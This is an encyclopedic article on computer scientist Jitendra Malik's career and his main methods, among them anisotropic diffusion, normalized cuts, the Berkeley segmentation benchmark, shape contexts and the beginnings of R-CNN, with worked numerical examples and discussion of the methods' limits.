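# Jitendra Malik: Career and Work in Computer Vision and Robotics

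## Education, posts, students and honours

Jitendra Malik (born 1960) is a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. He works on computer vision, the study of how machines can infer facts about the world from images or video. The National Academy of Sciences describes his research as building models and algorithms that infer properties of objects, people and places from an image. This is hard because a digital image is only a grid of brightness and colour values. The grid doesn't mark where a horse ends and the grass begins, or how far away the horse is, and a white wall in shadow can produce the same values as a grey wall in sunlight.

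Malik divides the problem into three tasks, which he calls the three R's. Recognition means naming what an image shows, such as a horse or a rider. Reconstruction means recovering the three-dimensional shape of a scene, object or body. Reorganization, which most researchers call segmentation, means dividing the image into regions that correspond to objects or their parts. Malik and nine colleagues set out the scheme in a 2016 article and argued that the three tasks help one another. A program that has grouped pixels into regions has a short list of candidates to name. Once it has labelled a region as a horse, it can use what it has learned about horses to correct the region's outline and estimate the shape of the animal's hidden side. The scheme is more a way to organize research problems than a testable theory, but most of his group's well-known methods fit into it easily.

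### Education and thesis

Malik was born in Mathura, in northern India, and earned a BTech in electrical engineering at the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Kanpur in 1980. He won the gold medal for the department's best graduating student, according to IIT Kanpur's alumni profile, *Prof. Jitendra Malik*. He completed a PhD in computer science at Stanford University in 1985 under Thomas Binford, a vision researcher known for describing solid shapes as a cross-section swept along an axis. Neurotree's *Jitendra Malik*, an entry in a database of academic lineages, lists his thesis as "Interpreting Line Drawings of Curved Objects".

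Malik's thesis addressed a reconstruction problem, which was to work out what each line in a drawing of solid objects stands for. David Huffman and Max Clowes had independently solved this in 1971 for objects with flat faces. A line in such a drawing can be a convex edge (the outer corner of a box), a concave edge (the inner corner of a room), or an edge where one surface hides another. Only a few combinations of these edge types are physically possible at each kind of junction, so a program can work through the drawing and discard the impossible ones.

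This scheme fails for curved objects, because some of their outlines are not edges. The outline of a ball is the set of points where the surface turns smoothly away from the viewer, and it moves across the surface when the viewer moves. Malik added a label for this kind of line, called a limb. He then worked out mathematically which labels can meet at each type of junction when surfaces are smooth except at creases, and wrote an algorithm that finds every legal labelling of a drawing. When a drawing had several legal labellings, he preferred the one with the fewest faces meeting at each corner, which mostly agreed with what people see.

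All of this assumed a perfect drawing, with no lines missing and no shadows, texture or surface markings. Photographs are not that clean, and extracting reliable edges from them was one of the problems Malik worked on in his first years at Berkeley.

### Berkeley, Meta and Amazon

Malik has been on the Berkeley faculty since January 1986. He became Arthur J. Chick Professor in 2002. His main post is in the Department of Electrical Engineering and Computer Sciences (EECS), and he also holds appointments in bioengineering, cognitive science and vision science.

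Malik's side appointments reflect research he has done. The National Academy of Sciences lists his group's perception experiments, which tested models of how people analyse texture and recognize things. It also lists methods for building atlases of gene expression for developmental biologists and for automating the analysis of electron microscope images. He has also worked on programs that track and count cars in traffic video.

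He has also run the department, although published accounts differ on when. CITRIS's *Jitendra Malik*, a biography from a University of California research institute, lists him as chair of the Computer Science Division in 2002–04 and of the whole of EECS in 2004–06. The IEEE Computer Society (2019), a professional body, gives 2002–2006 for the division and adds a second EECS term in 2016–2017. The CITRIS biography probably predates the second term, since it mentions no honour later than 2011. The division dates do conflict, and if the longer term is right, Malik held both chairs at once for two years. That is possible, but it seems more likely that one post followed the other, as in the CITRIS biography.

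In January 2018, while keeping his professorship, he became research director and site lead at the Menlo Park office of Facebook AI Research (FAIR), which later became Meta's Fundamental AI Research. By then his interests were moving from interpreting images to using them to control a body. Meta made him vice president for robotics research in 2025, and in January 2026 he announced that he was leaving the company.

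Later in 2026, he joined Amazon's Frontier AI and Robotics laboratory (FAR), where he is vice president and distinguished scientist. He also remains at Berkeley. Amazon gives few public details about the group. Its job advertisement *Applied Scientist, FAR (Frontier AI & Robotics)* describes the aim as reimagining robotics "from the ground up".

### Students and postdocs

Malik has supervised 27 completed doctorates, according to his CITRIS biography. By 2019 the IEEE Computer Society counted more than 60 doctoral students and postdoctoral fellows, and the total has since passed 80. Malik has said that he tries to teach them to choose problems that are ripe. His group's two attempts to recover the pose of a human body, twenty years apart, are a good example of what ripeness involves.

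Christoph Bregler and Malik made the first attempt in 1998, using video. They treated the body as a chain of rigid segments and described each segment's motion relative to its neighbour with a "twist", which compactly describes a rotation combined with a shift. With twists, small changes in the image depend almost linearly on small changes in the joint angles, so a program can update the pose from one frame to the next by solving a simple system of equations. A person still had to set the pose in the first frame.

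The second attempt, in 2018, needed only a single photograph. Angjoo Kanazawa, then a postdoc at Berkeley and later a faculty member there, worked with Malik and others on Human Mesh Recovery, a neural network that estimates the pose and shape of a full three-dimensional body. Few photographs come with a measured 3D body to learn from, so the team trained the network on two weaker signals. The joints of the estimated body had to line up with joints that people had marked in the photograph, and the body had to resemble real ones, as measured by a second network trained on body scans and motion recordings. Bregler had none of the main ingredients in 1998: large sets of marked photographs, a standard statistical model of the body, and deep networks.

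Paul Debevec, who finished his doctorate in 1996, worked on reconstructing buildings. With Camillo Taylor and Malik he made Façade, a system in which a user marks edges in a few photographs and matches them to the edges of simple blocks such as boxes and pyramids. The program then solves for the blocks' sizes and the cameras' positions, and lays the photographs over the model to show the building from new viewpoints.

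In 1997, Debevec and Malik followed this with a method for high dynamic range imaging, which captures scenes with too much contrast for one exposure, such as a dark room with a bright window. They photographed the same scene at several shutter speeds. Because the light a camera collects is the scene's brightness multiplied by the exposure time, they could solve for the camera's response to light and the true relative brightness of every point. Film-makers use both techniques for visual effects, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Jitendra Malik*. Debevec later led graphics research at the University of Southern California and then at Netflix.

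Shubham Tulsiani began working on reconstruction in the 2010s. With Abhishek Kar, João Carreira and Malik, he showed how to estimate the 3D shape of an object from one image by first learning how shapes vary within its category. Chairs, for example, vary in regular ways, and a program that has learned those ways can estimate the parts of a chair that the photograph doesn't show. The work won the best student paper prize at a leading vision conference in 2015, and Tulsiani became a professor at Carnegie Mellon University.

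Two of the earlier students worked mainly on reorganization. Pietro Perona (PhD 1990) developed anisotropic diffusion with Malik, which smooths an image without blurring its edges. They also built a model of how people see the boundary between two textures at a glance. Perona became a professor at the California Institute of Technology, where he led the creation of Caltech 101, an early recognition benchmark (a shared dataset with a fixed scoring rule for comparing methods). Jianbo Shi worked with Malik on normalized cuts, a method for dividing an image into regions, and moved to the University of Pennsylvania.

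The largest group of Malik's students worked on recognition. Serge Belongie (PhD 2000) worked with Malik and Jan Puzicha to devise shape contexts, a way of comparing outlines. He is now at the University of Copenhagen.

Alexei Efros (PhD 2003) studied how to recognize what people are doing when they are only about thirty pixels tall, as in a long shot of a football match. At that size a program cannot find arms and legs, so Efros, Malik and two fellow students kept the figure centred in a small window, measured how each patch of the window moved between frames, blurred the result, and looked for the closest match among labelled clips. Efros is now Malik's colleague at Berkeley.

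Alexander Berg (PhD 2005) was one of those fellow students. He later worked with Subhransu Maji and Malik to speed up a standard type of classifier that labels a new image by comparing it with stored examples. Classification time had grown in proportion to the number of examples, and their approximation made it independent of that number. Berg also helped to run the ImageNet competition, whose results established deep learning's reputation in computer vision, and became a professor at the University of California, Irvine. Ross Girshick, a postdoc, led the work on R-CNN, which brought deep networks to object detection, and later spent years at FAIR.

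It is hard to say how much of this to credit to Malik, because Berkeley attracts strong students and several of these people did their most cited work after they left. But the projects share an approach across three decades. Most involved finding a representation that made a task people do without effort tractable to compute, then testing the result on real images.

### Honours

Malik's early honours include a Presidential Young Investigator Award in 1989 and a Berkeley prize for excellence in teaching in 2000. His major honours came after 2010. The National Academy of Engineering elected him in 2011 for "contributions to computer vision and image analysis", and the American Academy of Arts and Sciences elected him in 2013. The latter's list of his contributions includes anisotropic diffusion, the work with Debevec, normalized cuts, recognition methods such as shape contexts and R-CNN, and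 models of human texture perception. He received a distinguished researcher award from the IEEE's technical committee for the field in 2013 and the K.S. Fu Prize of the International Association for Pattern Recognition in 2014.

The National Academy of Sciences elected Malik in 2015. His primary section there is computer science and his secondary section is applied mathematics, a field the Academy says he has both drawn on and contributed to.

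Malik then received the 2016 Allen Newell Award, which the Association for Computing Machinery and the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence give jointly for career contributions that have breadth within computer science or connect it to other disciplines. In 2018, the International Joint Conferences on Artificial Intelligence gave him its Award for Research Excellence, which goes to researchers who have sustained a high standard throughout their careers.

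The IEEE Computer Society gave him its Computer Pioneer Award in 2019 for his leading part in making computer vision "a thriving discipline". The citation names mentorship alongside research and leadership, which is unusual for such a prize. The Royal Society (2026), the UK's national academy of sciences, announced his election as a Fellow on 27 May 2026, in a list of more than 90 people that also included Manindra Agrawal, the director of IIT Kanpur. IIT Kanpur says he was elected for his pioneering contributions to computer vision and artificial intelligence.

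He has also won several test-of-time prizes, which conferences award to papers about ten years or more after publication. These include the Longuet-Higgins Prize, for papers from the Conference on Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition (CVPR), and the Helmholtz Prize, for papers from the International Conference on Computer Vision (ICCV). Published counts differ. IIT Kanpur lists four, with Longuet-Higgins Prizes in 2007 and 2008 and two Helmholtz Prizes in 2015. The IEEE Computer Society counted five in 2019 because it credits him with three Helmholtz Prizes.

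Neither count includes the Longuet-Higgins Prize that the R-CNN paper won in 2024. The prizes are easiest to confirm for five papers: normalized cuts, the tracking work with Bregler, and R-CNN from CVPR, and shape contexts and the Berkeley segmentation dataset from ICCV. If the IEEE Computer Society is right about a third Helmholtz Prize, the total is six.

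## Smoothing and segmenting images: anisotropic diffusion and normalized cuts

Photographs contain noise and fine texture as well as the outlines of objects, so a program that looks for outlines usually smooths the image first. The standard method is Gaussian blurring, which replaces each pixel with an average of its surroundings, weighted toward nearer pixels. More blurring removes larger details. In a picture of a tree, the veins of the leaves disappear first, and then the leaves merge into a single green treetop. In 1983 Andrew Witkin proposed keeping the whole series of increasingly blurred copies, which he called a scale space, so that a program could look for structure at every level of detail.

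Blurring ignores the boundaries of objects. The green of a tree's leaves mixes with the blue of the sky long before the leaves merge with one another, and the remaining edges drift from their true positions. In *Scale-Space and Edge Detection Using Anisotropic Diffusion*, Perona and Malik (1990) proposed a method meant to smooth inside each region before smoothing across its boundary.

### Anisotropic diffusion

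Gaussian blurring has the same effect as letting brightness spread through the image like heat through a metal plate. Heat flows from hot to cold at a rate proportional to the temperature difference, and a plate of uniform metal conducts equally well everywhere. Perona and Malik made the conductivity depend on the image:

I_t = div(g(|∇I|) ∇I)

Here I is the brightness, I_t is its rate of change, and ∇I is the gradient, which gives the direction and steepness of the change in brightness across the image. The operator div gives the net flow into each point. The function g is the conductivity. It is near 1 where the gradient is small and falls towards 0 where the gradient is large. If g is 1 everywhere, the equation is the ordinary heat equation. Ideally g would be 1 inside every region and 0 on every boundary, but the boundaries are not known in advance. Perona and Malik estimated them roughly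 from the gradient and updated the estimate at every step.

Each pixel exchanges brightness with its four neighbours. The flow between two pixels is their difference in brightness, s, multiplied by g(s). One of the functions Perona and Malik used was g(s) = 1/(1 + (s/K)²), where the constant K sets how large a difference has to be before the program treats it as an edge.

In a single-row example with K = 10 and a step size of 0.25, a pixel of value 12 sits between neighbours of 10 and 52. The difference on the left is −2, where g is about 0.96, so the flow is −1.92. The difference on the right is 40, where g is 1/17, so the flow is 2.35. The sum is 0.43, and a quarter of that moves the pixel from 12 to about 12.1. Ordinary diffusion would add a quarter of −2 + 40, moving the pixel to 21.5 and going a long way towards erasing the edge.

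The method can also sharpen an edge. With this g, the flow grows with the difference until the difference reaches K, then shrinks. In a ramp with the values 10, 20, 40 and 50, the flow across each difference of 10 is 5, but the flow across the middle difference of 20 is only 4. The second pixel therefore loses more than it gains and drops to 19.75, the third rises to 40.25, and the gap between them widens from 20 to 20.5.

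If the step size is at most 0.25, each pixel's new value is a weighted average of its old value and those of its four neighbours. No pixel can become brighter than the brightest of these five or darker than the darkest, so the process creates no new bright or dark spots. Mathematicians call this a maximum principle.

In Perona and Malik's test images, edges stayed sharp until they disappeared, and the junctions where several edges meet survived. Junctions matter because line-drawing methods like the one in Malik's thesis depend on them. The usual alternative was John Canny's 1986 edge detector, which blurs the image, finds the points where brightness changes most steeply, and then needs extra stages to thin and link the edges. Diffusion made those stages almost unnecessary, although it took more computation on an ordinary machine. Perona and Malik compared the results by eye on a handful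 of pictures, which was normal at the time.

Perona and Malik also noted that the method preserves noise and smooths away real edges when the noise produces steeper gradients than the edges do. They added that a single K doesn't suit an image whose contrast or noise varies a lot from place to place. They set K either by hand or to the 90th percentile of the gradients in the image.

The name "anisotropic diffusion" has caused some confusion, because specialists now often reserve "anisotropic" for later methods that smooth more along an edge than across it. In Perona and Malik's equation, g is a single number at each point, so the flow is always parallel to the gradient.

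### Why the equation should not work

Mathematicians soon objected that the equation is ill-posed. A well-posed equation has a solution, has only one, and gives similar results for similar starting images. The difficulty is easiest to see in one dimension with K = 1, the form studied by Gobbino and Picenni (2023), in *Monotonicity properties of limits of solutions to the semi-discrete scheme*:

u_t = (1 − u_x²)/(1 + u_x²)² · u_xx

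Here u is the brightness, u_x its slope and u_xx its curvature. Where the slope is below 1, the fraction is positive and the equation behaves like the heat equation. Where the slope is above 1, the fraction is negative and the equation behaves like the heat equation running backwards in time. This sharpens edges, but it also amplifies tiny disturbances, and finer disturbances grow faster.

Perona and Malik had noticed this and answered that the maximum principle rules out ripples. Their answer assumes that a smooth solution exists. Bernd Kawohl and Nikolai Kutev later proved that no such solution lasts for all time if the starting image has slopes above the threshold. There are too many "weak" solutions, which satisfy the equation only in an averaged sense. *A class of forward-backward regularizations of the Perona-Malik equation with variable exponent* (2025) cites a proof that the one-dimensional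 equation has infinitely many.

Programs that use the method are much more stable than this suggests. Their main visible fault is staircasing, in which a smooth slope breaks up into flat steps separated by jumps, creating false edges in gentle shading. The oceanographer Eric Posmentier had seen the same thing in 1977, when he used a similar equation to simulate how salt mixes in the sea. *A Game of Scales* (2026) estimates the size of the steps in a simplified model, in which a small extra term of strength ε⁴ penalizes curvature. On a ramp, the distance between jumps is proportional to ε^(2/5) and is shorter on steeper ramps. Weakening the extra term therefore makes the steps smaller but doesn't remove them.

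One reply to the objection came in 1992, when Francine Catté, Pierre-Louis Lions, Jean-Michel Morel and Tomeu Coll proposed computing g from a slightly blurred copy of the image while still diffusing the image itself. They proved that the new equation has exactly one solution. The change also helps with noise, because blurring flattens the steep gradient around an isolated bright pixel, which the original method would protect. However, the user has to choose how much to blur, and the method becomes less sensitive to real details smaller than the blur.

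Another reply was that a computer solves only a grid version of the equation, and a grid cannot represent ripples finer than a pixel. Gobbino and Picenni explain that for any fixed grid in one dimension, there is exactly one solution. Neither its maximum nor its total variation, the sum of all its ups and downs, ever increases. They proved that both properties also hold for every limit the solutions can approach as the grid becomes finer.

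In the same paper, Gobbino and Picenni start with a hill so gentle that its slope never reaches the backward range, and approximate it on finer and finer grids. By slightly changing a few values near the top, they can make those values stay close to their original height while the rest of the hill sinks. They caution that a satisfactory theory of the method's stability is "still out of reach".

A result by Massimiliano Morini and Matteo Negri, cited in *Asymptotic analysis of higher-order perturbations of the Perona–Malik functional* (2026), partly explains why the grid version gives sensible pictures. Diffusion gradually lowers an energy, a number computed from the whole image. On a fine grid with suitable scaling, this energy approximates a version of the Mumford–Shah functional, a well-known segmentation criterion that penalizes both variation inside regions and the total length of the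 edges between them. The grid method is therefore close to one designed for segmentation. But the result concerns only the energy and does not establish where the diffusion of a particular photograph will end up.

### Normalized cuts

Diffusion produces a cleaner image but doesn't divide it into regions. Tracing the remaining edges isn't enough either, because a single gap in a horse's outline joins the horse to the grass. Shi and Malik's normalized cuts method chooses where to divide the image by considering all of it at once. They presented the method in 1997 and published it in full in 2000 as *Normalized Cuts and Image Segmentation*.

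They treat the image as a graph, a set of nodes joined by weighted edges. Each pixel is a node, and the weight w between two pixels measures how likely they are to belong to the same object. For a black-and-white photograph they used

w = exp(−(brightness difference)²/σ_I²) × exp(−(distance)²/σ_X²)

and set w to zero for pixels more than r apart. Nearby pixels of similar brightness thus have a weight near 1. The constants σ_I and σ_X control how quickly the weight falls. Colour, texture or motion can replace brightness in the same formula.

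Segmenting the image means cutting the graph into two sets of nodes, A and B. The value of a cut, written cut(A,B), is the total weight of the edges between the sets. Zhenyu Wu and Richard Leahy had already tried choosing the cut with the lowest value, and had noticed that it tends to separate isolated pixels from the rest of the image. Such a pixel has few strong connections, so the edges cut to remove it have little total weight.

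For example, a graph might consist of two triangles whose edges all have weight 1, joined by an edge of weight 0.3, with a stray node attached to the first triangle by an edge of weight 0.2. The natural division is between the triangles, which requires cutting the edge of weight 0.3. Separating the stray node requires cutting only the edge of weight 0.2, so the minimum cut isolates that node.

Shi and Malik's remedy was to divide the cost by each side's total connections and add the two results:

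Ncut(A,B) = cut(A,B) × (1/assoc(A,V) + 1/assoc(B,V))

V is the set of all nodes, and assoc(A,V) adds up the weights from every node in A to every node in the graph, so it counts edges inside A twice. The stray node's only connection is the edge of 0.2, so separating it cuts all its connections. The other side's connections total 12.8, which makes the Ncut 0.2/0.2 + 0.2/12.8, or about 1.02. Separating the triangles, with the stray node left on the first one's side, gives 0.3/6.7 + 0.3/6.3, or about 0.09, so the natural division now has a much lower Ncut.

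The share of its connections that each side keeps is 1 minus the share that the cut removes. Making the two sides as separate as possible, as the formula measures it, is therefore the same as making each side as tightly connected as possible.

Finding the best normalized cut exactly is NP-complete, as Christos Papadimitriou proved even for graphs laid out on a grid. In practice this means that nobody knows an algorithm that is fast on every large case. Shi and Malik therefore solved an easier problem. Give each node i a number y_i, with one value for all nodes in A and another for all nodes in B. For suitable values, the Ncut equals the sum of w_ij(y_i − y_j)² over all pairs of nodes, divided by the sum of d_i y_i², where d_i is the total weight at node i. If y_i can be any real number, the best y is a solution of

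(D − W)y = λDy

W is the matrix of weights and D is the diagonal matrix of the totals d_i. The equation is an eigenvector problem, for which fast methods exist. The smallest λ is 0, and its eigenvector gives every node the same number, so it doesn't separate the nodes into groups. The program therefore uses the eigenvector with the next smallest λ.

In the small graph, if the stray node and the bridge meet the first triangle at different corners, that λ is about 0.08. The eigenvector is roughly −1.2 at the stray node, −1.1, −1.1 and −0.9 on the first triangle, and 1.0, 1.2 and 1.2 on the second, so splitting at zero recovers the best cut. λ is a little below the true minimum of 0.09 because the easier problem allows more choices of y.

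Real images often have no clear splitting point, so Shi and Malik tried several and kept the one with the lowest Ncut. They then repeated the process on each piece until the Ncut of any further division exceeded a set limit. That limit determines whether a person comes out as one region or as a head, a shirt and two arms.

Computing the eigenvector was slow in the 1990s. The program took about two minutes to process an image of 100 by 120 pixels on a 200 MHz Pentium. A version that worked at several resolutions took about 20 seconds for 300 by 400 pixels on a slightly faster machine. Choosing the weights was a harder problem. Shi and Malik set them by hand, and their texture measure depended on direction, so it treated areas of a zebra with differently angled stripes as separate regions.

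The method also has trouble with large, uniform areas such as sky. The eigenvector changes gradually across such an area, and many cuts have nearly the same Ncut, so the program may split the sky at an arbitrary place. Shi and Malik had the program skip eigenvectors that vary smoothly, but this could also keep it from reaching later eigenvectors that contained good divisions. The later eigenvectors were less reliable in any case, because the error from replacing two values with real numbers builds up with each one.

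### The Berkeley Segmentation Dataset

Like Perona and Malik, Shi and Malik judged their results by showing pictures. Recognition researchers could count how many digits or faces a program got wrong, but segmentation had no comparable score. Martin, Fowlkes, Tal and Malik (2001) set out to provide one in *A Database of Human Segmented Natural Images* by asking people to segment images.

The researchers chose 1,000 photographs of natural scenes, each with at least one recognizable object. The first participants were students in a graduate vision class, who used a program to split images by drawing around parts of them. The researchers kept the instructions deliberately vague, asking for pieces of about equal importance that each represent "a distinguished thing in the image" and suggesting between 2 and 20 pieces. The first results were 150 segmentations of 50 images by 10 people. When the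 paper appeared, the collection had grown to 3,000 segmentations of 800 images.

People often disagree about how much detail to mark. One person outlines a face, and another also outlines the eyes. The team did not want to count this as an error, so their score ignores differences where one person's region lies entirely inside the other's. For each pixel, they measured what fraction of the region containing that pixel in one segmentation lies outside the region containing it in the other. They combined these fractions into a local error, which lets either person be more detailed at each pixel, and a stricter global error, which requires the same person to be more detailed throughout.

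| Segmentations compared | Local error | Global error |
|---|---|---|
| Two people, same image | 7% | 11% |
| Normalized cuts and a person, same image | 22% | 28% |
| Two people, different images | 30% | 39% |

The last row is a rough estimate of what chance would produce. People agreed well with one another, even though the number of pieces they drew for the same image could differ by a factor of ten. Normalized cuts did better than chance but scored closer to chance than to people, even when the program used texture and contour cues and was given the number of regions from the human segmentations. People had an advantage because, unlike the program, they could recognize a face or a dog. Martin and colleagues accepted this because they wanted a standard that didn't assume any particular method.

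The score has a serious loophole because a program gets an error of zero if it puts every pixel in its own region or the whole image in a single region. Both count as differences in detail. The comparison is fair only when the numbers of regions are similar. The group later scored boundaries instead. Precision is the share of a program's boundary pixels that lie close to a boundary drawn by a person, and recall is the share of the human boundaries that the program finds. The F-score combines them in a single number between 0 and 1, which is high only if both are high.

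Martin, Fowlkes and Malik also used the human segmentations to train a boundary detector. They pointed out that the Canny detector looks for sudden steps in brightness, which is a poor description of boundaries in natural images because texture is everywhere. A zebra's stripes, for example, contain many such steps, but hardly any are on the animal's outline. Their detector places a disc over each pixel, cuts it in half at various angles and compares the brightness, colour and texture of the halves. Training determined how much weight to give each kind of difference.

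Arbelaez, Maire and colleagues (2011), in *Contour detection and hierarchical image segmentation*, combined this detector with normalized cuts. They looked for places where an eigenvector changes sharply and added those to the local evidence for a boundary, rather than using the eigenvectors to cut the image. A gradual change in an eigenvector across the sky therefore adds little evidence for a boundary. A final stage turns the contours into a hierarchy of regions, so a user can choose the level of detail afterwards.

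On a version of the dataset enlarged to 500 images, this system reached an F-score of 0.73. Normalized cuts alone scored 0.64 and the Canny detector 0.60, while people scored 0.80 against one another. A decade of work had closed more than half of the gap between normalized cuts and people. Most of the gain came from better evidence about where boundaries are and better use of the eigenvectors.

Neural networks closed the rest of the gap. Maninis, Pont-Tuset and colleagues (2016) wrote that the dataset had been the "testbed of choice" for fifteen years, and their own network found contours and regions in 0.8 seconds per image. By 2017 the best networks scored slightly above 0.80. The human score is below 1 largely because people choose different levels of detail, and a network trained on many people's drawings can learn which boundaries most of them will mark. The networks' scores therefore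 don't show that they detected boundaries better than people did. Once networks had reached these scores, researchers could no longer learn much from the benchmark about how far programs were from human ability.

### Segmentation now

Current systems learn segmentation from far larger collections. Meta trained Segment Anything, released in 2023, on about 1.1 billion outlined regions in 11 million images. Ross Girshick, Malik's former postdoc, co-authored the paper. A user clicks on a point or draws a box, and the network outlines the object there. A click on a shirt could mean the shirt or the whole person, so the network can return several outlines at different levels of detail. The Berkeley team found the same ambiguity when they asked people to divide up photographs.

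SAM 3, which Meta released in November 2025, also accepts a short phrase such as "yellow school bus". It outlines every matching object in an image and can follow them through a video. Such a system largely merges segmentation and recognition, since it has to recognize a bus to outline one. Meta reported that SAM 3 reached 75–80% of human performance on a new benchmark with about 270,000 concepts. It was weaker on specialized concepts, such as medical terms, unless it had extra training.

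The older methods remain useful where training data is scarce or where a user needs to know exactly what a program does to an image. Medical imaging software still includes Perona–Malik diffusion and its later variants for reducing noise in scans. The method needs no training examples, and its few settings have a clear meaning, although a poor choice of K can erase a faint boundary.

Normalized cuts are now also used with neural networks. TokenCut (2022) and CutLER (2023) take a network that has learned from images without human labels, and use its internal descriptions of small image patches to compute the weights of the graph. These weights reflect what the network has learned about objects, so two differently coloured parts of a dog can be strongly connected, which was very hard to achieve with weights set by hand. Both methods then solve Shi and Malik's eigenvector problem to separate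 objects from the background. CutLER also uses the resulting outlines to train an object detector without any human-drawn outlines.

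## Recognizing objects: from shape contexts to R-CNN

After dividing an image into regions, a program still has to recognize what they show. Malik's group produced two well-known recognition methods, about thirteen years apart. Shape contexts compare an object's outline with stored examples, using a description that the researchers designed by hand. R-CNN uses a convolutional neural network (CNN), which learns small image filters in successive layers from labelled examples. Malik was sceptical of such networks for most of the years between the two methods.

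### Shape contexts

Two handwritten 5s can look alike to a person but have few dark pixels in the same places. *Matching Shapes*, by Belongie, Malik and Puzicha, builds on the biologist D'Arcy Thompson's observation that a simple deformation often turns a drawing of one form into a drawing of a related one. If a gentle bend turns one handwritten digit into another, the two are probably the same digit. To find the bend, a program must first work out which points on the two shapes correspond.

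The program runs an edge detector and samples about 100 points along the edges, which don't have to be corners or other special points. It then describes each point by where the others lie. It centres a grid like a dartboard on the point, with 12 sectors and 5 rings, and counts the other points in each of the 60 cells. These counts form a log-polar histogram, which is the point's shape context. The rings get wider with distance on a logarithmic scale, so the description is more precise about nearby points than distant ones. For a point at the top left of a 5, most of the others lie below and to the right, no matter who wrote the digit.

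Moving the shape doesn't affect the description, because all positions are relative to the point. Dividing every distance by the average distance between points removes the effect of size. Turning each grid to follow the direction of the outline can also remove the effect of rotation, but with digits this would make 6 and 9 hard to tell apart.

The cost of matching point i on one shape to point j on the other is

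C_ij = ½ Σ_k (h_i(k) − h_j(k))² / (h_i(k) + h_j(k))

where h_i(k) is the share of the other points that fall in cell k. The division makes a given difference matter more in a sparse cell. In raw counts, 4 points against 6 would add 0.2 to the cost, while 0 against 2 would add 1.

The program finds the one-to-one matching with the lowest total mismatch score, because if every point took its best-matching partner, many points could end up with the same one. This is a standard problem that the Hungarian method solves exactly. The program also adds dummy points with a fixed mismatch score, so that a point with no good partner can be matched to a dummy.

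Next, the program warps one shape onto the other with a thin plate spline, a formula based on how a thin metal sheet bends. The warp is smooth and brings the matched points close together, but they don't have to line up exactly, which keeps noise from distorting the result. The warped shape is easier to match, so the program repeats the matching and warping, typically for three rounds in total. This took about 0.2 seconds for a pair of shapes on a 500 MHz Pentium III.

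The final distance between two shapes combines the remaining differences between their shape contexts, the differences in the image around matched points, and the amount of bending. The program gives a new shape the label of the nearest stored examples. For digits, it uses the most common label among the three nearest.

MNIST is a benchmark of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. The shape-context program, which used a hand-designed description of shape, got 63 of the test digits wrong. In *Shape Context* (2000), Belongie, Malik and Puzicha reported this 0.63% error rate as better than that of any other published method. The previous best, 0.7%, came from a combination of CNNs that Yann LeCun's group had trained on all 60,000 digits and many artificially distorted copies. The shape-context program needed only 20,000 stored digits.

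The result on the MPEG-7 silhouettes was less decisive. This benchmark has 70 classes of 20 shapes each. The score is the share of a shape's own class that appears among its 40 closest matches. Shape contexts scored 76.5%, almost the same as the best earlier method. Bai, Yang and colleagues later reached 91.61% in *Learning Context Sensitive Shape Similarity by Graph Transduction* (2009) by combining a variant of shape contexts with the similarities among the stored shapes.

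The method is slow when there are many examples. At 0.2 seconds per comparison, checking one digit against 20,000 others would take more than an hour. In *Efficient Shape Matching Using Shape Contexts*, Mori, Belongie and Malik reduced the work by first comparing only a few shape contexts to discard unlikely candidates.

Clutter is a more basic problem. Digits and silhouettes come on blank backgrounds, but in a photograph of a horse in a field, the edges of the grass fall into the same cells as the edges of the horse. The program can match the stray points to dummy points, but by then the stray points have already changed the horse's shape contexts. A fence that hides the legs also changes the counts. A solid object has a different outline from each side, so the program has to store several views of it. In 2003, a version by Greg Mori and Malik read 92% of the distorted words in one common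 type of CAPTCHA despite the busy backgrounds, but each image contained a word from a short list that the program had been given.

### The 2012 ImageNet result

Like shape contexts, most recognition systems of the next decade combined a hand-designed description of the image with a fairly simple learning method. The most popular descriptions, SIFT and HOG, record the directions of edges in small blocks of the image. By 2010, progress on PASCAL VOC, the main benchmark for object detection, had slowed. *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation* (Girshick, Donahue and colleagues, 2013), which introduced R-CNN, attributed the small gains of 2010–2012 to combining existing systems and making minor changes to them.

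In 2012, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a CNN, later known as AlexNet, in the ImageNet competition. They had trained it on 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories. Programs could give five categories for each test image, and an answer counted as wrong if the right category was not among them. AlexNet had an error rate of about 15%, compared with about 26% for systems with hand-designed features, according to Manning's textbook chapter *The AlexNet Moment*.

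Malik attended the workshop where the Toronto team presented the result. He later recalled that everyone was impressed, but that people disagreed about how general it was. Nobody knew whether other groups could reproduce it, because the training method adjusts the network in small steps and can get stuck at a mediocre solution. The main doubt was about object detection. AlexNet's headline result was for naming the main object in an image, often a large one near the centre. A detector has to find every object of several kinds, mark where each one is, and report nothing when there are none.

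The doubt was reasonable, although the Toronto team had partly answered it. The 2012 competition had a second task in which programs also had to draw a box around an object of the category they named. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2013) reported in *Detecting avocados to zucchinis* that the Toronto network led on that task too. They also found that the 562 ImageNet categories with the hardest objects to locate were comparable to PASCAL VOC in object size and in how well random guessing would do. But a program could succeed by finding a single object, so the task was still much easier than full detection.

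Malik may have influenced Hinton's decision to compete, although the evidence comes from the participants' recollections. In 2017, Malik wrote that he had told Hinton that vision researchers would want results on the real-world datasets they used themselves. Many of them regarded MNIST as a toy. Malik added that he liked to think the conversation helped inspire AlexNet.

Hinton gave a different emphasis when he spoke to Tom Mitchell on *Machine Learning*, a podcast about the field's history. He said that Sutskever had realized a neural network would win on ImageNet and wanted Krizhevsky to work on it, while Hinton "didn't really want to". Hinton said LeCun had seen the same opportunity but could not persuade anyone in his laboratory to take it up. Hinton counted Malik and Andrew Zisserman, a vision researcher at Oxford, among "our most vigorous opponents", but praised them for looking at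 the results and admitting that he had been right.

These accounts are compatible, since Malik could have given the advice and Sutskever could still have chosen the project. But they don't support the claim that Malik persuaded Hinton to enter ImageNet in particular, because Malik mentions real-world datasets in general and Hinton credits Sutskever.

### R-CNN

At Berkeley, Ross Girshick, Jeff Donahue, Trevor Darrell and Malik tried to settle the workshop argument by testing AlexNet's design on PASCAL VOC. In this benchmark, a system must draw a box around every object from 20 categories, including dogs, bottles and sofas. A box is correct if the area it shares with the true box is at least half of the total area the two cover. Researchers call this ratio intersection over union (IoU). Two boxes of equal size, one shifted sideways by a third of its width, have an IoU of exactly 0.5.

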